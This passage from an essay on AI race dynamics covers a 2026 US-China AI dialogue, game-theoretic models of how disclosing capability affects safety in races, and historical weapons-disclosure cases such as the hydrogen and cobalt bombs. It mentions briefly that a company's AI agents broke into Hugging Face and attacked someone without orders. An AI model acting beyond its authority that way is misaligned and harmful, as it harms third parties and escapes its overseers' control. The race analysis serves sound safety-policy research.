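Less than two weeks later Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions of the agreement. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Otherwise the texts nearly match. Both provide for the two sides to exchange views on risks and benefits, and for a channel to tell each other about incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

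The American name doesn't mean that Washington had adopted Bostrom's idea. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it. (ChinaTechNews credits him with coining the phrase, 12 years after Bostrom put it on the cover of a book.)

The publicity about Astra may have made the agreement easier, but it didn't start the diplomacy. Officials from the two governments had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in the spring that the governments were considering official talks under Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. The incident channel seems to owe more to events in 2026, since the break-in at Hugging Face showed how an American company's agents could attack someone without orders.

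In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the trip Bessent said neither side should have any illusions about their differences. He wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. After the meeting he said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Biden and Xi had publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions, but the only public evidence for it is Bessent's account.

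In Shenzhen Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement includes no limit on how fast either country's companies may build superintelligence.

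## What race models say about revealing how far each side has got

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 that their newest models had dangerous hacking abilities, rival companies learned how far the two had got. They all knew already that models could be trained to hack. Most of the earlier disclosures were about ideas or methods, which can give a rival something to work on. A rival that is already at work learns from a disclosure of progress whether it is ahead or behind.

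Game theorists have mainly studied disclosures of progress. Their models usually assume that everyone is already in the race. They measure the chance that a competitor in a hurry causes a disaster, for instance by building an AI that nobody can control, rather than how fast the technology advances.

### Giving up safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

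A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. That seldom makes up for a difference in capability when µ is 10, but it often does when µ is 1. A large µ therefore describes a technology in which capability matters more than willingness to drop precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

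Armstrong and his colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that there are two teams and that neither knows any capability, even its own. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s, and letting the rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain from winning is es. But the team had an even chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected gain, ε × es/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/2, when

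s = µ / 2e

or 1 if that is smaller. With n teams the 2 becomes n.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the equilibrium for two teams is s = c / (1 + e), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability. For example, when e = 1, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, so the leader must cut its own safety to Δ to stay ahead.

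### Two teams with numbers

With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 2/2 = 1 if neither knows its own or the other's capability, and there is no risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The table shows the chance of disaster for two pairs of teams and the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
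|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

The stronger team sets its safety at 0.8 when it knows nothing about its rival. If it learns that the rival is just behind, it cuts its safety to 0.2. If it learns that the rival is far behind, it can raise its safety to 1, the maximum. Learning the rival's position can therefore lower the team's safety by much more than it can raise it, which is why more knowledge makes the race more dangerous on average.

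The difference grows when skill matters more. With µ = 4, the formulas give a risk of 8 per cent if capabilities are private and 23 per cent if they are public. A private race is dangerous only when both teams are weak, which happens 25 per cent of the time at this setting, but a public race is dangerous whenever the teams are close, which happens 44 per cent of the time.

The result can reverse when enmity is lower. At e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56 per cent if capabilities are private and 42 per cent if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise teams to share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise to keep their knowledge secret, though they admit that secrecy can hinder trust.

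In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but this is hardly possible now. In 2013 Armstrong and his colleagues could argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. The companies that test their models in 2026 know much more, so their choice is between keeping that knowledge private and making it public.

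### When a small lead may not be enough

In the 2013 model the slightest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption and keep the payoffs. In their version two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the chance that a state wins depends on its lead in score:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

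The number m is the race's decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one. (Decisiveness is not the same as a decisive strategic advantage. It describes how surely a small lead wins the race, whereas the size of the prize enters the model through enmity, since a state that would be at the winner's mercy loses more by coming second.)

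Emery-Xu and his colleagues compare the same three cases as before, in which capabilities are unknown, private or public. They find that the race is at least as safe when capabilities are unknown as when they are private, and that a more decisive race is usually riskier. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on m. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

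As in the table, disclosure makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut safety to win if they learn they are close. Decisiveness determines how bad the second effect is. Suppose two states have exactly equal capabilities, both public, and e = 1. If one cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by about εm/4, and winning is worth s. The cut also reduces its expected payoff by ε/2, as before. The gain and the loss are equal when s = 2/m. The chance of disaster is then 90 per cent if m is 20, 60 per cent if m is 5, and zero if m is 2 or less.

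As races become less decisive, risk falls much more slowly when each side's progress is private than when it is public. A weak state that can't see its rival's progress still takes risks, and it now wins more often by luck. So public knowledge is better in the early stages of a technology, when nobody can tell which effort will pay off, and private knowledge may be better near the finish. Estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed show how uncertain an early race can be. They ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

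The number 6 applies only to this example, and nobody has measured m for a real race. States act on what they believe m to be. If excited reports lead a government to believe that progress will be quick and certain, it will behave as if m were high, and Emery-Xu and his colleagues warn that such hype may add to the danger needlessly.

They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This raises the risk whatever the states know about each other. It also makes a wide gap less reassuring, because a state that knows it is far behind may go on testing carelessly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that players who are behind become careless. But the researchers found this in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and the risk in their game fell only on the player who took it.

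### Khrushchev's missiles

Emery-Xu and his colleagues look for the two effects in history. In October 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the Americans hurried to catch up. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and his colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its real strength.

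The rest of the story fits the model less well. The Americans had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so learning that they were far ahead didn't stop them building more. The Manhattan Project was similar. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail, but the people running the project went on taking risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. By then each programme had its own staff, budget and supporters, which the model leaves out. The missile race was also about building more weapons, while the model is about how carefully a state builds one.

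### Rivals that can watch and respond

In both models each side chooses only once, so it can't offer to slow down if the other does. In two 2026 papers, firms can watch each other over time, and knowing about a rival usually helps.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development may bring a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point. If they find out late, racing forever can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops alone loses ground until its rival notices.

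A firm can have reason to stop racing even if its rival would be slow to notice. In the numerical example, endless racing is an equilibrium only if a firm takes, on average, more than 15 times as long to notice that its rival has stopped as a disaster takes to arrive. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of achieving it is enough reason for a firm to stop.

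But faster news can also do harm if each firm thinks the other may never stop. They might still both stop at once, but if each will soon be able to see whether the other has stopped, each would rather keep going until it has seen. Fudenberg and Koh therefore call transparency "double-edged". In their example, a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. Stopping together breaks down once the average delay in news is shorter than about 2.3 times the average wait for a disaster. A firm does better by stopping first only when the delay falls below about 0.56 times that wait. Between these two thresholds, both firms race until the disaster comes.

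Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), came out in September, soon after Amodei called for a slower pace. In it, firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and danger begins when the most advanced model gets ahead of that research. Firms may be able to keep to the pace of safety research because each knows that if it cheats, the other will race.

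Hidden work weakens this threat. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and each firm releases its models a year after building them. A firm that secretly races gets six months' work ahead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead. If the danger is small, the firms won't keep to a slower pace even with hardly any delay. If the danger is great, they can keep to it however long the delay. If the danger is moderate, they can keep to it only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal progress before release, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI models.

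So whether disclosing progress helps depends largely on what the rivals can do next. If each can only decide how careless to be, finding out that the race is close makes it more dangerous. If they can slow down together and detect cheating, they need to know each other's progress to do so.

### What the models leave out

The largest omission from these models is the decision to enter the race. In the 2013 and 2023 models, every team is racing from the start, so they can't show whether a disclosure would have led Stalin to fund a hydrogen bomb or China to study the neutron bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that most states never invested in nuclear weapons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two countries a choice between racing and a moratorium, but still assumes a known gap between them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*,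 find that if the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Their model covers how firms divide resources between speed and safety, but not disclosure.

The models also leave out false beliefs, because in the "public" case everyone knows the true capabilities. Khrushchev's public boast was false, and the Americans believed something like it. Even accurate news may mislead a rival about intentions, as when Russian officials took the nuclear primacy article for American policy. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state knows whether it would use a decisive strategic advantage to violate the other's sovereignty, but the other doesn't. The paper examines whether the stronger state can show that it would hold back, which it can't do just by revealing its capability.

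Each state in these models is also a single decision-maker. Emery-Xu and his colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and expect democracies to mind more. They find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But their model has no voters, newspapers or allied governments, and publicity delayed the American neutron bomb through all three.

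Finally, these models assume that disclosure doesn't change any team's capability. In practice, a company that demonstrates what its model can do may also show others how to do it, or at least which approach works. The 2013 model gives a rough idea of the effect. In the earlier example, teams with capabilities of 1.6 and 0.4 face no risk of disaster when both numbers are public. If the stronger team's announcement also taught the weaker one enough to raise its capability to 1.0, the gap would shrink from 1.2 to 0.6. The leader would cut its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 40 per cent.

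## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases cover a state's decision to enter the race, which race models leave out. The table lists ten disclosures from these cases, with two each for the early Cold War bombs and for biological weapons. The fourth column gives the furthest step the rival reached, whether or not the disclosure contributed, and the fifth gives an estimate of how much time the disclosure saved the rival.

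| Disclosure | What it revealed | What the rival already knew | Rival's furthest step | Advance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French neutron count, April 1939 | Technical detail | Germany knew that fission releases neutrons | Study | Weeks to 6 months | Good: two German groups wrote to ministries |
| Use of chaff over Hamburg, July 1943 | Proof that it works | Germany had the idea by 1942 | Deployment | None for the idea, perhaps a year or more for its use | Fair: mostly timing |
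| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Proof that it works | Soviet spies had reported the coming test | Deployment | Months, perhaps 1 to 2 years | Good: decree two weeks later |
| Truman's hydrogen bomb announcement, January 1950 | A rival's intention | Two Soviet groups had worked on it since 1948 | Deployment | Under 1 year, possibly 4 | Very good: Beria's private letter |
| American article on germ weapons, 1970 | Attention to a known idea | The Soviet Union had 40 years of experience | At least a test | 0 to 3 years | Weak: the documents are secret |
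| American warnings of germ attacks, 1997–1999 | Attention to a known idea | Al-Qaeda knew of the Tokyo attack | Programme | Unknown, possibly over 2 years | Very good on motive: private message |
| *Washington Post* on the neutron bomb, June 1977 | Attention, and a rival's intention | The idea had been public since 1959 | Test | 0 to 3 years | Weak: undated recollection |
| Nuclear primacy article, March 2006 | Attention, which Russians mistook for intention | Russian planners knew their own weakness | No new step | 0 to 1 year | Good on alarm, poor on spending |
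| American plans for military AI, 2014–2016 | A rival's intention | China already funded AI and owned an autonomous weapon | Deployment | 0 to 1 year for the 2017 plan, unknown for weapons | Fair: open journals only |
| Essays on a superintelligence race, 2024–2025 | Attention to a known idea | The Politburo had mentioned AGI in 2023 | A phrase in a plan | About zero for spending | Weak and recent |

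Five of the ten ranges begin at or near zero, and all five are for disclosures made since 1970. Governments may have become harder to provoke, but the more likely reason is that historians can't yet read the government papers from those years. Al-Qaeda's motive is the only clear one after 1970, and only because a thief sold the computer that held the evidence.

### Techniques and plans

Published technical detail, such as the French neutron count or the Smyth report, probably sped up the German and Soviet programmes by months at most. A published measurement helps only a laboratory that is working on the problem, which can often make the measurement itself. Detail that spies took from inside a weapons programme helped more.

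Hiroshima and Truman's announcement gave Soviet physicists hardly any technical help, yet Stalin acted on each within a month. In a radio discussion on 26 February 1950, printed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950), Hans Bethe said he had opposed talking about the hydrogen bomb before Truman made his decision. Such talk, he said, told the Russians that the Americans thought the bomb feasible and were making it, which more or less "forces them to do the same". Stalin was signing his two decrees at about that time. Bethe was right about the effect but seems to have blamed the wrong disclosure, because Senator Johnson's remark of November 1949 does not appear in what is known of the Soviet decision.

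The difference probably depends on who reads the news. Reports of a technique told scientists little in most of these cases, because they already knew it or were close to it. Reports of what an enemy intends matter more to ministers, who control the money. Maslov's appeal of 1941, which rested on published foreign research, got no decision from the Soviet government, but Truman's plan prompted one within weeks. Ministers can also mistake an article for a plan, as Russian officials did in 2006 because the article was in *Foreign Affairs*. A speculative piece in an authoritative journal can therefore alarm a government almost as much as an official statement.

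The political scientist Matthew Evangelista offers a reason why Soviet leaders reacted more readily to foreign weapons than to their own scientists. In his Cornell thesis, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, he used declassified archives and Russian sources to compare how the United States and the Soviet Union came to build tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s. American scientists and officers promoted a new weapon until it had strong support in the bureaucracy, then justified it by pointing to a foreign threat. The centralised, compartmentalised Soviet system stifled such initiatives. But, as he explains in his 1988 article *How technology fuels the arms race*, its leaders could concentrate resources from the top, and they answered American innovations by mass-producing weapons of their own.

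The Soviet hydrogen bomb fits this account well, since the physicists got no order until the Americans moved. The germ weapons programme fits it less well, because Ovchinnikov started its expansion from below, although he reportedly won the money by telling the leadership what the Pentagon would do. If Evangelista is right, news of a rival's weapon could start a programme in Moscow, while in Washington it helped to justify one that laboratories already wanted. His evidence concerns American weapons, however, which Soviet spies would have noticed without any publicity. It supports the claim that states race, but it can't show how much newspapers add to the race.

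The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) argues that the United States was never the leading cause of an action-reaction race. It points out that the Soviet Union sometimes did nothing after the United States acted, and sometimes acted when the United States had done nothing. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a good example of the second pattern, because it expanded after Nixon gave up such weapons. But Beria's letter makes the institute's claim hard to accept for the timing of the hydrogen bomb.

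### Inventions made more than once

People who think a rival would have found the idea anyway can draw on a century of research into simultaneous discovery. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. More recently, (Roughly) Daily quotes Brian Potter on Alexander Graham Bell, who beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours, and on Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, who each invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

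The sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that only those made once, which he called singletons, need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Merton (1963) added that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly drawn attention to multiples over the previous century and a half.

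The 1922 list can't show how common multiples are, because Ogburn and Thomas collected only cases that supported the theory. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel inventions made between 1420 and 1901. A fair test would start from a random sample of inventions and count how many had a second inventor. Some of their cases are also doubtful. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, but their boats may have been rather different. Independence is hard to prove too. For example, anyone in Germany could read Whittle's patent from the early 1930s.

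*Multiple Discovery* (2026) describes critics who object that the theory doesn't account for singletons, discoveries made only once. A defender can answer that publication stops other people from searching, so a discovery may look unique only because its author published first. That is often true, but it makes the theory almost impossible to refute.

Secret weapons research is a better test, because a secret discovery doesn't stop anyone else from looking. The gaps between discoveries vary widely in these cases. Three teams counted the neutrons from fission within about a month of each other. Weizsäcker and Cockcroft had the idea of a plutonium bomb within seven months of Turner's unpublished paper. A second country came up with chaff about five years after the first, and with sarin six years after. The fission researchers had all just read the same papers and were looking for the next step,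 which suggests that open science shortens the gap by starting everyone at the same moment. Chaff and nerve agents came out of separate national projects without a shared start.

Even when a discovery is bound to be made again, it may take a long time. Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished when he died in 1810, and other scientists later rediscovered them. One was the relation between voltage and current, which he found in 1781 and Georg Ohm published in 1827. Fermi's team in Rome split uranium in 1934 without realising it. That year the chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, and physicists ignored her for more than four years. Under Merton's hypothesis, a rival will in principle make the same discovery, but how much sooner publication brings it about depends on when the rival would have made it anyway.

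### What the rival could afford

A rival's resources had less effect on whether it began work on a weapon than on what it achieved. Al-Qaeda may have gained more time from American warnings than the Soviet Union did from Truman's announcement, but it abandoned its laboratory, while the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. Great powers already knew of most of the ideas, so publicity could only raise an idea's priority. A poor group could learn something new from a public warning but lacked the people to use it.

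The contrast between foil and tabun showed that a weapon's cost matters as much as the rival's wealth. Early knowledge of a cheap weapon can quickly lead to early use. Lewis and colleagues' argument about numerous, unskilled misusers applies most strongly to such weapons, including small drones, which are closer in cost to foil than to tabun.

### What governments choose to reveal

Governments choose deliberately which military capabilities to disclose. A secret capability can't deter an enemy, but an enemy who learns about it may find a way to defeat it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this difficulty with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but doesn't reveal it in time to deter an attack. They advise governments to ask whether a capability is unique and how easily the enemy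 could counter it.

In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed that Americans had listened to Soviet air defence radio, to show that Moscow was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down. Other interception methods were available, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist changing their procedures. East German intelligence also reported an American project called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command systems. The Americans kept quiet about that one, apparently because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses quite easily. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) similarly concludes, from a long study of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond.

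In one real case, the rival didn't already know about the capability. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring then told Moscow, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. A well-informed scholar who had published the same facts would have done the same damage to the American navy. But the leak also made a first strike against the Soviet Union less practical, because submarines that the enemy can't find are the safest means of retaliation.

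Official announcements are a misleading sample of public discussion. If officials hold back whatever a rival could easily use, historians who study announcements will find that these taught rivals little technique. Groves followed this rule with the Smyth report, and OpenAI kept Astra's full hacking abilities from most customers. These cases don't show that it is safe for a scholar to publish without anyone checking the text.

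James Holmes of the US Naval War College recommends that governments show what a weapon can do, such as sink ships at a certain distance, but hide the technical data behind it (Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*). This protects the weapon but doesn't prevent a race, since one followed Truman's announcement, which also gave away no technical data.

Some strategists even want the rival to react. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing information to provoke competitors into spending money on countermeasures to a threat they only partly understand. Some of Fan's Chinese colleagues suspected that the Third Offset was such a trick. A disclosure designed to provoke spending is poor evidence about the effects of ordinary publications.

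### Alarms that nobody answered

Studying famous cases can lead historians to greatly overestimate how often alarming articles provoke rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 such articles appear and rivals visibly react to five. A historian finds all five, but only about five of the other 95. Half of the articles she knows about provoked a rival, although only one in twenty of all 100 visibly did. Even if secret archives hid five more reactions, the true rate would be only one in ten.

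Several of the famous publications had earlier counterparts that drew less attention. The Natural Resources Defense Council simulated an American strike on Russia five years before Lieber and Press did, without causing a comparable stir. *US News & World Report* called the neutron bomb a death ray 18 years before Pincus wrote about it. Rosebury's *Peace or Pestilence* was half a century old when Zawahiri asked for it. The main difference was timing, and for Lieber and Press also the standing of the journal, while the content had changed much less.

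The cobalt bomb is a harder test for the view that publicity speeds up races, because the publicity was enormous and the rival was a great power. In the February 1950 broadcast, Szilard said hydrogen bombs could easily be rigged to spread lethal radioactivity by adding an element that becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons. He calculated that burning about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen in this way could kill everyone on earth. He named no element on the air, but his footnote to the printed text gave cobalt as an example. He also suggested that a country losing a war could force its enemy to stop by threatening to kill everyone.

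David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the broadcast three days later, saying that the speakers' suggestions "contained ideas the Russians may not yet have thought of". Szilard replied that people in a burning house ought to know about the fire, and that he would use only published information. He added that the scientists' silence until Truman announced his decision "might have been a mistake", although in 1939 he had begged his colleagues to keep quiet. Bethe, on the same programme, regretted the earlier talk but wanted a full debate now that the decision was public. He said that without one, military plans would come to depend on the hydrogen bomb, as they already did on the atomic bomb.

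James Arnold of the University of Chicago then estimated that a bomb able to kill nearly everyone would take five to ten years and cost between $4 billion and $40 billion, according to the newspaper report *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*. He thought cobalt was the only practical element and saw no "immediate danger" that anyone would build one. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that many responsible scientists now feared public panic more than public indifference. The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) complained that the *New York Times* had treated the death of the human race as a matter of cost and mechanics.

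In 76 years no state is known to have built a cobalt bomb. Britain put cobalt pellets into a small test in Australia in 1957, but only to measure the explosion, and the method failed. In November 2015 a Russian slide, supposedly revealed by accident, showed a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would contaminate wide areas, and observers in several countries suspected it would carry a cobalt warhead. Geist (2016), in *Would Russia's undersea "doomsday drone" carry a cobalt bomb?*, thought the drone was probably real but probably wouldn't have a cobalt warhead. Cobalt might force an enemy to abandon territory without killing many people at once, but nobody could predict where the contamination would settle.

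A cobalt bomb's fallout could also poison the country that used it, which is probably why no government is known to have built one. Szilard gave rivals a principle, a calculation and a reason to want the weapon, but governments with hydrogen bombs could already destroy their enemies without that risk. Publicity can hurry a government towards a weapon it expects to be useful, but is much less likely to make a weapon useful. A secret Soviet study of the cobalt bomb may well exist, since studies cost little, but a deployed weapon would be hard to hide for so long.

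### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

Public debate did help to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the Bravo bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of six megatons, but it reached 15, according to a caption in the reissue of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. The 1954 article *Experiment in Annihilation* describes the panic in Japan, where people ate a million pounds of tuna a day and doctors in Osaka planned to examine 51 residents with mild blood disorders.

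Scientists later measured fallout in milk and in children's teeth, and thousands of them signed a petition against testing that the chemist Linus Pauling took to the United Nations. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests from late 1958 until 1961. In August 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The protests were one of several reasons for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962, both wanted to make it harder for other states to get the bomb, and both had just completed large series of tests. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which made up most of the United States' nuclear explosions, so it reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race.

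France and China, which refused to sign the treaty, give a rough idea of what might have happened without it. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, stopping after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and China continued until 1980. Without the public alarm, the superpowers could plausibly have gone on for another ten years, with far larger arsenals to test.

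Campaigners against atmospheric nuclear tests had two advantages over campaigners against most other weapons. Fallout landed on the voters of the governments that caused it, whereas few people have felt threatened by a missile fuse. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric explosions from a distance, so a government that stopped testing would know whether its rival had stopped too. Governments couldn't be as sure about underground tests and left them out of the test ban. They have no similar way to know whether a rival has stopped work on military AI.

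Keeping fallout measurements secret would have protected some information about the bomb's design. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out from Japanese measurements that most of Bravo's energy had come from the fission of ordinary uranium, and he published this in 1955. The Soviet Union had found its own design in spring 1954 and tested it in November 1955, so Rotblat's article can have saved it very little time. Secrecy would also have denied parents and legislators the facts that turned them against the tests.
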